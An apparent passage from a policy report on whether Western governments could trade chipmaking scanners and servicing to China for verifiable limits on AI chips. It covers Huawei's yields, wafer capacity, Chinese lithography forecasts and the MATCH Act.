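Large dies make this difficult. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. The same density of defects gives a yield of about 35 per cent for the dies in the Ascend 950 and 18 per cent for those in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 for this reason.

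The offer would most obviously help by supplying inspection, etch and deposition tools. According to a CSIS account reported by Wccftech, SMIC needed more of all three, and two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, could buy them legally. Industry sources told CSIS that the two companies had assured American suppliers that the tools were only for chips less advanced than 14 nanometres. This account relies on unnamed sources, but it suggests that SMIC was short of these tools when it had plenty of scanners.

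Production is also slow. J.P. Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A scanner that started work in January 2028 would add no finished accelerators until about September.

Packaging looks less restrictive for now, because Chinese companies have decades of experience in it and can still import many of the tools. But Huawei's plans will make packaging harder. Epoch AI expects most of the performance gains in the next two Ascend generations to come from putting more silicon into each package, and a failed package wastes all the good dies and scarce memory inside it.

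### Who else wants the wafers

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that China produces fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, and aims to reach 100,000 within one to two years. The estimates may differ partly because SMIC's fabs were not running at full capacity.

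At a 20 per cent yield, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 8,700 wafers a month. That would be around 15 per cent of Patel and colleagues' figure for 2026, but more than 40 per cent of Nikkei's.

If Nikkei is closer to the truth, Huawei has to compete for wafers. Phone processors use the same production lines and are more profitable for SMIC, because their smaller dies have better yields. Cambricon, a rival designer of AI chips, wants to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets. New supply is coming slowly. Hua Hong, SMIC's main Chinese rival, is expected to add only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2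 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

A real shortage of wafers would make ten scanners more valuable, particularly if they went to a restricted fab that cannot easily buy them. But Beijing could also relieve the shortage by moving scanners or orders between fabs. The scanners China already has could print far more than 20,000 advanced wafers a month, so a fab stuck at that level is probably also short of other tools, or of engineers who can raise the yield.

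### What ten scanners would mean for China's share of computing power

The offer would probably add far fewer than 2.6 million accelerators in the first year or two. If HBM remains the limit and Huawei does not make more chips with slower memory, the offer would add almost none. It would add 750,000 if Huawei used the extra dies to double its output of 950PRs.

Each 950 has about half the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a common unit, so an extra 750,000 would equal about 380,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts Huawei's total output for 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. The extra chips would increase Huawei's output by over 40 per cent, but would equal less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

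*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers a larger increase. It calculates that even if Huawei made two million accelerators in 2026, the company would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

About 10 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power the companies rent abroad.

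Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which is more computing power than the 750,000 extra 950PRs would provide. Legal imports could matter even more. Ten scanners are a small concession compared with decisions such as allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. The think tank IFP calculated that the H200 sales under discussion would supply about four times as much computing power as China could make itself in 2026.

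Any fixed addition also becomes a smaller share of total output as chip production grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. By 2028, Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year, and an addition of 380,000 would be about 0.4 per cent of that. This small share is less reassuring to a government that worries about what China could do with a particular amount of computing power, regardless of how much other countries have.

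### Servicing compared with scanners

Ten scanners would enlarge China's fleet by about 3 per cent. Servicing that kept the existing fleet running for 3 per cent more hours would add as many exposures, and losing all servicing could remove far more. Most of those exposures are used to make memory and chips for phones, cars and other ordinary products, so servicing is worth much more to China than its effect on AI accelerators would suggest. This makes it a good thing to offer, because it gives Beijing a reason to keep the bargain that has little to do with how many Ascends Huawei can make.

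The scanners will matter more later in the decade, as Chinese HBM becomes more plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Chinese supplies for Huawei. It also notes that SMIC's wafer output could become the limit if Huawei paired more computing power with each unit of memory.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which 18 times as many Chinese wafers go into HBM as at the end of 2026. That equals 24 million to 36 million accelerators like the 950. On the low case's figures, making them would take about 90 to 140 immersion scanners running all year, or 40 to 55 if yields reached 50 per cent. Memory makers would need many more. Ten scanners delivered in 2027 could add a good deal to China's output in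 that scenario, and they might have more than 25 years of use left.

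## Judging whether Beijing would want the offer

China would gain from more tools and from secure servicing, but Beijing might still reject the conditions. It has held up purchases of American AI chips that Washington had approved, and it is spending heavily to replace the machines that the offer would supply.

### What China has asked for

The US and China held an official dialogue on AI safety in 2024. Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says the US sent technical experts to describe the risks both countries shared, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. McGuire ran US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, so his account comes from one side, but China's later requests are consistent with it.

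In August 2025, shortly before a deadline in the trade talks, China asked the US to relax its chip controls. According to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, China argued that the controls made it harder for Chinese companies to produce their own AI chips. One insider said that relaxing them would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". The only specific request in the reports was for easier access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not lithography tools.

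Presidents Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. In the days before that summit, China's commerce ministry publicly attacked the MATCH Act. But US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the summit that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls", according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*.

MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China feeling less need for relief as it becomes more self-sufficient. An analyst quoted by the Atlantic Council says Beijing tolerates the existing controls partly because it expects no sudden, sweeping new ones. The MATCH Act could upset that expectation. Sinolytics' *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* says Beijing sees the bill as a possible trigger for renewed escalation.

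At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also extended their trade truce by two months and left technology restrictions for the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

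The next round made no further progress. Washington announced new technology restrictions days before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

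In 2025 China wanted the US to lift controls that held back Chinese chipmakers, while in 2026 its public efforts were mostly aimed at preventing new ones. A promise to keep servicing available fits the second aim better than an offer of scanners. However, Beijing calls the MATCH Act illegitimate and may refuse on principle to make concessions in exchange for protection from it.

Beijing may also be able to win concessions by supplying minerals, which would give it less reason to let foreigners check its AI chips. In July 2025 the US let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with American controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that this was in return for access to Chinese rare earth magnets. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate there would be no such trade.

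### Why China turned down Nvidia's chips but still buys scanners

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The Commerce Department approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But China's commerce ministry reportedly held up the purchases because of possible security risks, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* also attributes the lack of deliveries by May to Chinese restrictions. The licensed chips were still not shipping in September, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

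Rhodium Group had predicted this kind of response. It argues that Beijing regards self-reliance as a matter of national survival and will not leave its economy dependent on its main rival. The government can also steer buyers without a formal ban. For example, energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically bar Chinese data centres from installing the H20, even if no one enforces them.

Beijing may accept chipmaking tools even if it refuses Nvidia's chips. An Nvidia chip takes a sale from Huawei, whereas a scanner helps SMIC make chips for Huawei, so foreign scanners for now serve Beijing's goal of self-reliance in chips. China still provided about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

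The tools and servicing on offer don't serve China's goal of self-reliance in chipmaking tools. In February 2026 a group of leading Chinese academics and executives, including some from the toolmaker Naura, proposed in the journal *Science and Technology Review* that China should have a secure 28-nanometre production chain of its own, stable production at 14 nanometres and a trial 7-nanometre line using only Chinese equipment. They called the creation of a Chinese ASML an urgent task. The proposals aren't government policy, but they probably give a fair idea of what planners want from the five-year plan that runs to 2030.

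Beijing already requires Chinese firms to buy half of their chips from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. It could protect Naura from Applied Materials as it has protected Huawei from Nvidia. Rhodium Group says Beijing generally restricts foreign products once Chinese companies can replace them, which suggests that it would most want the tools China is furthest from making. The other governments would be least willing to supply those tools.

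Servicing keeps valuable machines running, but it also keeps Chinese fabs dependent on foreign companies, which is why the supplying governments like it. Beijing may accept servicing as a temporary necessity without considering it worth a lasting concession.

The H200 episode also suggests that Beijing might be wary of governance features on its own chips. If its commerce ministry worries about security risks in Nvidia's chips, it will probably worry more about a feature whose stated purpose is to let outsiders check or limit Chinese chips.

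### China's first immersion scanners

The offer will lose value as China learns to make the tools itself. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started producing immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, in a report carried by The Straits Times. Two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan. It has no website and shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a scanner developer linked to Huawei. Reuters' source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's oldest scanner maker. By the end of July, Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, designed for 28-nanometre chips, and fabs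 had started testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

SMIC was already testing a 28-nanometre scanner from Yuliangsheng in 2025. This was a change, because Chinese fabs have tended to avoid domestic scanners. SMEE built a prototype scanner for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but has sold almost none of them since. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a homegrown scanner in its fab.

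Aishengna's planned output is small. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) contrasts five machines a year with ASML's 130. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need more than 17 years to replace the roughly 350 immersion scanners in China. But ten ASML scanners could print nearly as many accelerators as Huawei makes in a year. If 20 Chinese machines worked as well as ASML's, China would have little reason to make concessions for ten foreign ones.

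Chinese-made scanners do not work as well as ASML's yet. Reuters' source said they were still far behind and needed more testing. J.P. Morgan's analysts said that making "a handful" of scanners is different from making scanners fit for mass production, which have to stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of runs.

A scanner that can print good 28-nanometre chips may be too inaccurate for the multi-patterning that 7-nanometre chips need. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, but TSMC did not use immersion scanners to make 7-nanometre chips commercially until 2018.

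Even so, Aishengna's machines could help China make AI chips before they can print those chips themselves. They could make ordinary chips, which would free ASML scanners to make accelerators. The offer could therefore start to lose value once the Chinese machines are reliable at 28 nanometres.

### Forecasts for 2030 and later

Forecasts of when China will catch up vary widely, partly because forecasters have different achievements in mind. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV scanners by 2030, along with EUV scanners not yet ready for commercial use. UBS analysts expect high-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners in two to five years, or roughly 2028 to 2031, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. They judged from Chinese patents for light sources and lasers that China was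 about where ASML had been in 2004.

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese scanners as a harder test. It makes two comparisons with the history of ASML and its industry.

One estimate compares whole industries. TSMC's commercial 7-nanometre production came in 2018, 30 years after the first DUV machine for research appeared in 1988. The same interval from SMEE's founding in 2002 would give 2032. Counting from each company's first DUV product would give a later date. ASML sold its first in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7-nanometre production, and SMEE sold its first in 2011, so the same interval would give 2038.

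The other compares machines. The forecast treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as roughly equal to ASML's scanners of 2007. ASML took eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, which could make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC began commercial production three years after that. Applying the same intervals to China gives 2033 for a comparable machine and 2036 for commercial production.

These dates are based on one company's experience. China could be quicker because it knows which approaches worked for ASML, can hire ASML's former staff and can take its machines apart. The third phase of China's national chip fund is looking to invest $48 billion in areas that include lithography. AI could also speed up the research, though the AI Futures Project considers the size of that effect very uncertain.

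China could be slower because its suppliers have less experience than ASML's. For instance, Chinese companies make less than 1 per cent of the photoresist that the country's more advanced DUV scanners need.

@lithos_graphein, the lithography engineer, thinks forecasts of around 2030 are wrong. The engineer believes Chinese planners have failed at lithography for nearly two decades because they treat it like the other chipmaking machines they have copied. The main evidence is that Nikon failed to get into advanced fabs, and a new Chinese company with worse machines should have even less chance. The engineer concludes that "Time is Washington's friend," expecting the chips China makes today to become obsolete while it struggles with lithography.

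The comparison with Nikon is good evidence about customers who are free to buy from ASML, but weaker evidence about SMIC's advanced fabs, which cannot easily buy new ASML scanners, or about a government that can push its fabs to accept an inferior machine. The engineer partly allows for this by assuming that China can keep buying and servicing some foreign scanners.

| Forecast | Immersion scanners | EUV scanners |
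|---|---|---|
| Patel | Fully domestic by 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 |
| UBS, reported by The Next Web | High-volume manufacturing in about 2028–2031 | No viable alternative to ASML's within a decade |
| AI Futures Project | 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale in 2032–2038 | 5-nanometre chips at commercial scale in 2037–2044 |
| @lithos_graphein | Well after 2030, and perhaps never while China can buy foreign scanners | No date |

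It seems most likely that China will start making decent 28-nanometre scanners in quantity around 2030 and will need several more years to use them for 7-nanometre chips. Much of the disagreement would then disappear, because Patel and UBS would be about right on the machines and the AI Futures Project about right on the chips.

### EUV and the other tools

China has built a prototype EUV scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the machine used parts from older ASML machines, and its sources said former ASML employees made it possible. The prototype produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. The government wants it to do so by 2028, although TrendForce says many observers think 2030 is more realistic. Even then, commercial production would still be a long way off. ASML needed more than ten years to get there from its demonstration machines.

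The prototype does little to reduce the value of DUV scanners or servicing in the next few years. It may affect Beijing's attitude more, because officials who expect to have EUV in the 2030s will be less willing to make permanent concessions for older machines.

China is much further along in etch and deposition. SemiWiki's *Can China Build a Self-Sufficient Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain Without ASML?* relays Japanese press reports that Naura is mass-producing equipment for 28-nanometre chips and that AMEC, another large Chinese toolmaker, is testing new tools. James says that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etch and deposition. KLA mainly sells inspection tools, so the comparison is weak, but sales of Chinese etch, deposition and cleaning tools have grown quickly since the controls began.

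American etch and deposition tools would probably be the first part of the offer to lose its appeal. The most specialised ones, such as those for the vertical wires in HBM, may stay attractive for longer. Servicing for ASML's scanners should keep its appeal longest, because Chinese fabs will still be using hundreds of them in the early 2030s even if Aishengna does well.

These dates matter because the more demanding governance features may not be in wide use until mid-2032 or later. If UBS is right, China could be making its own immersion scanners in volume by then, and would have little reason to finish introducing those features in return for a few more foreign scanners. If the AI Futures Project is right, foreign scanners would still be useful, but less so each year. Offering scanners makes more sense in return for simpler features that China could add soon, such as location checks in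 software.

The forecasts also affect when to make the offer. If the suppliers' advantage is about to disappear, they should bargain while they still have it. If the engineer is right that Washington's position will improve with time, the suppliers can wait.

### McGuire's case for pressure first

McGuire thinks the US should not bargain over export controls at all. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind in AI than about dangerous AI systems, and so treats safety talks as a way to get technology. By his estimate, China is about eight months behind the US and believes it can catch up, so he expects it to reject any agreement that would slow it down, and to break any that it did sign.

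He considers three ways for the US to change this. It could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope it keeps its promises. It could tighten them enough to widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Or it could wait for a frightening AI incident, comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis, to change minds in Beijing.

McGuire favours the second, which he calls "maximum pressure". He argues that if China were far behind and saw American AI as a serious threat, it would want a deal that put even modest limits on the US. He expects it would then comply, for fear that superior American AI would detect any cheating. He accepts talks in the meantime, but only if they are about safety and leave out export controls. The exchange considered here would not meet that condition, because it involves relaxing export controls.

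His warning about China's motives is hard to dismiss. A government that wants to make its own chips could turn down Nvidia's and still be eager for lithography scanners, so Beijing's refusal of the H200 doesn't necessarily contradict him. Such a government would see governance features as something it had to accept to catch up, and would have an incentive to make them as weak as it could.

Other parts of his argument apply less well to this exchange. He rejects a concession that would let China catch up, whereas ten scanners would probably add very little compared with Nvidia's output. He also says that nobody could verify an agreement with China. That is a reason to be careful about relying on one, but also a reason to build the means of verification, which the governance features are meant to provide.

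McGuire's own evidence raises a problem for the pressure strategy. He reports that Chinese military strategists believe arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Officials who share that belief might be especially unwilling to make concessions from a position of weakness. Pressure would also have to work before China could replace the foreign tools, which may take only a few years on UBS's forecast.

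### Replies from advocates of cooperation and from Chinese scholars

Charlie Andrade's student essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) gives the most direct reply. Andrade draws on the political scientist William Norris, who argues that economic pressure works only if the target needs the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, cannot buy the product elsewhere, and can tolerate the concession. Andrade argues that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up something it considers vital to its existence.

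Immersion scanners meet the condition about alternative suppliers better than most products. Whether they meet the condition about need is less clear, because the US and its allies depend on Chinese minerals. The last condition is the most useful for deciding what to ask for. Beijing might be able to accept a check on which city an accelerator is in, but it is unlikely to accept a licence that would let Washington switch off Chinese data centres, whatever tools it was offered in return.

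Andrade would start with small steps based on shared dangers, such as a channel for reporting incidents and common ways to measure what AI models can do. The two governments have since agreed on an incident channel, and the US doesn't appear to have loosened its chip controls to get it. This is only weak evidence against McGuire's view that Beijing only wants technology, because China gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a channel that doesn't limit its AI development.

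In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, makes a more modest case for trading concessions. She notes that the US eased some controls on AI chips while China suspended export controls on rare earths, and she sees gradual progress away from the confrontations of early 2025. Both steps were easy to reverse, unlike delivering a scanner.

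Many Chinese experts would rather reduce China's need to bargain. The paper in *Science and Technology Review* describes American controls on design software, silicon wafers and chipmaking equipment as an attempt to contain China, and proposes building a Chinese supply chain in response. Rhodium Group suggests another reason for Beijing to take this view. The Trump administration justified selling the H20 partly by arguing that Huawei would soon have a chip as good. If Chinese progress leads Washington to relax its controls, Beijing may expect to get more later without giving anything in return.

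### Are export controls a good bargaining chip?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that controls on chips give the US as much leverage as Washington thinks. Smugglers get around the controls, and developers such as DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, have built strong models with less computing power. Countries can also gain an advantage by spreading AI widely through their economies, which does not always require the largest models. Chatham House would rely on several layers of control, including checks on who can use advanced systems through the cloud and limits on the computing power used for training.

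The argument about smuggling is much weaker for chipmaking tools. A smuggler can hide a few Nvidia chips in a shipment, but a lithography scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, according to Tom's Hardware, and needs regular servicing by ASML. Chatham House itself named advanced lithography as a gap in China's capabilities in *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026).

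The point about efficiency is more serious, because if computing power matters less to AI, extra accelerators are worth less to Beijing, and it should concede less for the tools that make them. But other governments would also learn less about Chinese AI from governance features on those accelerators. Each side would get less from the exchange and give up less, so it would not necessarily be a worse bargain for either. Computing power does not seem to have become less important yet. McGuire notes that Chinese AI companies and officials repeatedly call American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development.

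Chatham House also criticises Washington for being unpredictable, which could be the greatest obstacle for Beijing. The Trump administration approved the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten the rules on chips and tools. Then, as Trump and Xi prepared to meet in Shenzhen, Cabinet members disagreed about how to respond to a scandal over advanced American chips reaching China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026). China would have to start redesigning its accelerators years before it received the full benefit of continued servicing, and it would be unwise to do that based on a presidential promise that Congress could overturn.

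## Getting the consent of Washington, The Hague and Tokyo

No single government can make this offer. The Hague decides whether ASML may ship a scanner, and Tokyo does the same for Tokyo Electron's machines. Washington controls what Applied Materials, Lam and KLA may sell and service. It also claims authority over some Dutch and Japanese machines because they contain American parts or depend on American technology, and Congress may soon extend that claim much further.

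### How the controls developed

The Dutch controls on EUV began with a scanner that SMIC ordered in 2018. The Dutch government licensed the export but let the licence lapse in 2019 after the Trump administration lobbied against the sale. Washington had to lobby because it could not block the sale under its own law, which covered a foreign machine going to China only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 per cent of the machine's value. The scanner reportedly fell below that level.

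This threshold is called the de minimis rule. A second rule, the foreign direct product rule, extends American export controls to items made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment depends on them, even if the items contain no American parts. In 2020 the US used it to stop TSMC making chips for Huawei.

In October 2022 the US began requiring American companies to get a licence to supply any Chinese fab making advanced memory, or logic chips at about 14 nanometres or below. American citizens also needed a licence to help these fabs, and the American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell to the same fabs, so the American companies lost business while China kept buying much of what it needed.

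American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023. They never published it, and each government acted under its own law. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 categories of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Japanese rules do not mention China, but exporters need an individual licence to ship there, while exports to 42 friendlier countries and regions get simpler treatment. The Netherlands began requiring licences in September for the NXT:2000i and newer scanners, and for some deposition tools.

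That left the older immersion scanners, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over them if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced fab. The claim did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself, as the Netherlands has done since September 2024. ASML has since applied for export licences to the Dutch government instead of Washington. The US used the same method in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to many more chipmaking tools but exempted those shipped from the Netherlands and Japan.

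### What approvals a scanner, an etcher and a service visit need

Suppose SMIC wants a 1980i scanner for its 7-nanometre lines. ASML applies for a licence from the Dutch government, which considers who will use the scanner and for what. Washington has no formal say, because the Netherlands itself now controls exports of that model, but the Dutch would be unlikely to approve this sale without consulting the Americans. If the scanner were for a fab making 28-nanometre chips, ASML would need the same licence but would have a much better chance of getting it.

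Tokyo Electron needs a licence from Japan's economy ministry to sell SMIC an etcher if the machine falls into one of the three categories of etching equipment on Japan's export control list. It can usually ship other models without a licence, even to companies on the American restricted list, because Japan does not apply that list. An equivalent etcher from Lam would need an American licence, which Washington would probably refuse.

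A service visit can require approval from more than one government. Suppose the light source wears out on one of SMIC's newer scanners. ASML needs Dutch approval to supply the part and do the work. If the part comes from Cymer's factory in San Diego, ASML also needs an American licence, because the part is an American export to an advanced fab. A part from Gigaphoton would come under Japanese rules instead. If a local engineer only recalibrates the scanner, using parts and software already at the fab, there may be no new export to license.

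The Dutch and Japanese governments have generally allowed servicing, even of machines that China could no longer buy, according to ChinaTalk. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu 2026) argues that servicing is helping China develop its own immersion scanners and that the US could respond under existing rules. If Chiu is right, Beijing has another reason to be wary of an American promise about servicing, because a president could break it without action by Congress.

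### What the MATCH Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is the original bill, from March. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Under both bills, US officials would list the most important tools and fabs, then ask every allied country that makes such tools to restrict them as tightly as the US does. If an ally did not do so in time, the US would apply its own controls to that country's exports.

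The March text names all DUV immersion scanners, however accurate, along with cryogenic etch, cobalt deposition and through-silicon-via tools. The April text still covers immersion scanners but no longer names the other three kinds. It also covers everything in two existing categories of the US control list, and any tool that an allied government already presumes it will not license for China. This makes it broader than Tom's Hardware reports, which describes immersion scanners as the only tools still banned for the whole country.

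The March text also names 15 Chinese companies, most of them toolmakers such as Naura, AMEC and SMEE, along with the chip companies SMIC, Huawei and Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The strictest rules would apply to any facility that one of these five chip companies or any Chinese toolmaker owned or had ever owned, and to their joint ventures and research partners. The April text drops the list and does not mention Huawei or Hua Hong. It still covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, all Chinese toolmakers, and the restricted facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, which an earlier defence law had singled out. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

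Both versions would bring foreign machines under American law by cutting the de minimis threshold to zero for these purposes and by covering any machine that contains a chip made, directly or indirectly, with American technology or equipment. It would be very hard to build a modern chipmaking tool that escaped this definition. For example, an etcher from Tokyo Electron contains ordinary control chips, and nearly every fab that could have made them uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam or KLA.

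The table compares the two texts with what news reports in early December said about the version that Congress was about to consider.

| Provision | March text | April text | December reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of listed tools to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Restricted, details not reported |
| Servicing in the fabs covered | Policy of denial | Licence required | US permission required |
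| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | One, of up to 90 days | One, of up to 60 days | Not reported |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | Not reported |

If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 17 August. The two earlier Dutch measures each came about 11 months after the American rules that prompted them. The Dutch government, which opposes the bill, would have to act at least three months faster to meet even the 240-day deadline.

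### The December 2026 defence bill

The MATCH Act's sponsors attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) because Congress has passed that defence bill every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The next day, Senate leaders withdrew a motion to begin debate, according to BillTrack50, and party leaders from both chambers have since been negotiating a joint version.

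Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. An earlier draft would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted tools in China, but the negotiators had softened it so that they would need American permission instead.

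Congress had not released the final text by then. The reported 150 days matches the March version, and the reported rule on servicing is closer to the April one, so the final text may combine the two.

The White House has not taken responsibility for the bill. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports a senior European official as saying that the White House responded to EU objections only by saying the bill was Congress's initiative. President Trump could veto the defence bill, but that would hold up the whole of US defence policy over one part of the bill.

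### Would the president still be free to make the offer?

Without the MATCH Act, a president could make the American part of the offer by telling the Commerce Department to approve licences. The published versions of the act would leave the president some of that freedom, more for servicing than for scanners.

Under the April text, a president could probably still offer servicing. American officials would have to require a licence for it, but the presumption of denial in the definition of countrywide controls applies only to exports. The president's freedom to offer servicing is less certain because officials would also have to certify every year that they and their allies review servicing licences "under the same standard". That could mean the same standard for American and allied companies, or the presumption of denial in the preceding clause. Anyone planning an offer of servicing should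 check how the final text resolves this.

Scanners would be harder to approve. A presumption of denial allows exceptions, so the government could in principle approve ten scanners one by one, but it would be doing so while certifying to Congress that its policy was to refuse such sales. The March text would make approval harder still, because its policy of denial leaves no obvious room for exceptions.

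Dutch approval could also lead the US to reimpose its own controls. Suppose the Netherlands matches the American controls in 2027, and the two governments later agree to let China have ten 1980i scanners. Under the April text, Commerce and State Department officials would have to put American controls back within 60 days if they found that an ally had "materially weakened" its controls, including through the way it handled licences. A president who wanted the deal could expect those officials to decide that ten scanners did not meet that test, but the next president's officials might disagree.

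The waiver could only postpone the deadline for allies, and only if they were already taking steps to adopt matching controls. Neither version has a clause that would let the president relax the restrictions in return for something from China. To keep this option open, Congress could add a narrow exception for exports under an agreement that includes verified limits on AI chips. Nobody appears to have proposed one, and it would be difficult to pass because both parties support the bill. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs all three measures, summed up the aim of one of them as "don't send equipment to make those chips to China".

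Both versions would expire after five years. If the bill became law in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, at least six months before the more demanding governance features are likely to be in wide use. China might then decide to wait for the law to end instead of making concessions to get relief from it. Congress could renew the law, but neither side could count on that when negotiating.

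### What the Dutch want

One of the Dutch government's two main objections to the MATCH Act is the cost to ASML. Estimates of that cost vary a good deal. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. J.P. Morgan estimates, according to 葉, that the proposed controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent.

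At its expected share of 20 per cent, China would have accounted for about €6.6 billion of ASML's 2025 sales. The $9 billion figure therefore seems to be based on ASML losing nearly all its Chinese business in a year of higher sales. J.P. Morgan's figure implies a loss of about half of that business, if China's share stayed the same. The lower estimate looks more plausible if the US would license some servicing, because the strictest rules would then apply to only some of ASML's Chinese customers and products.

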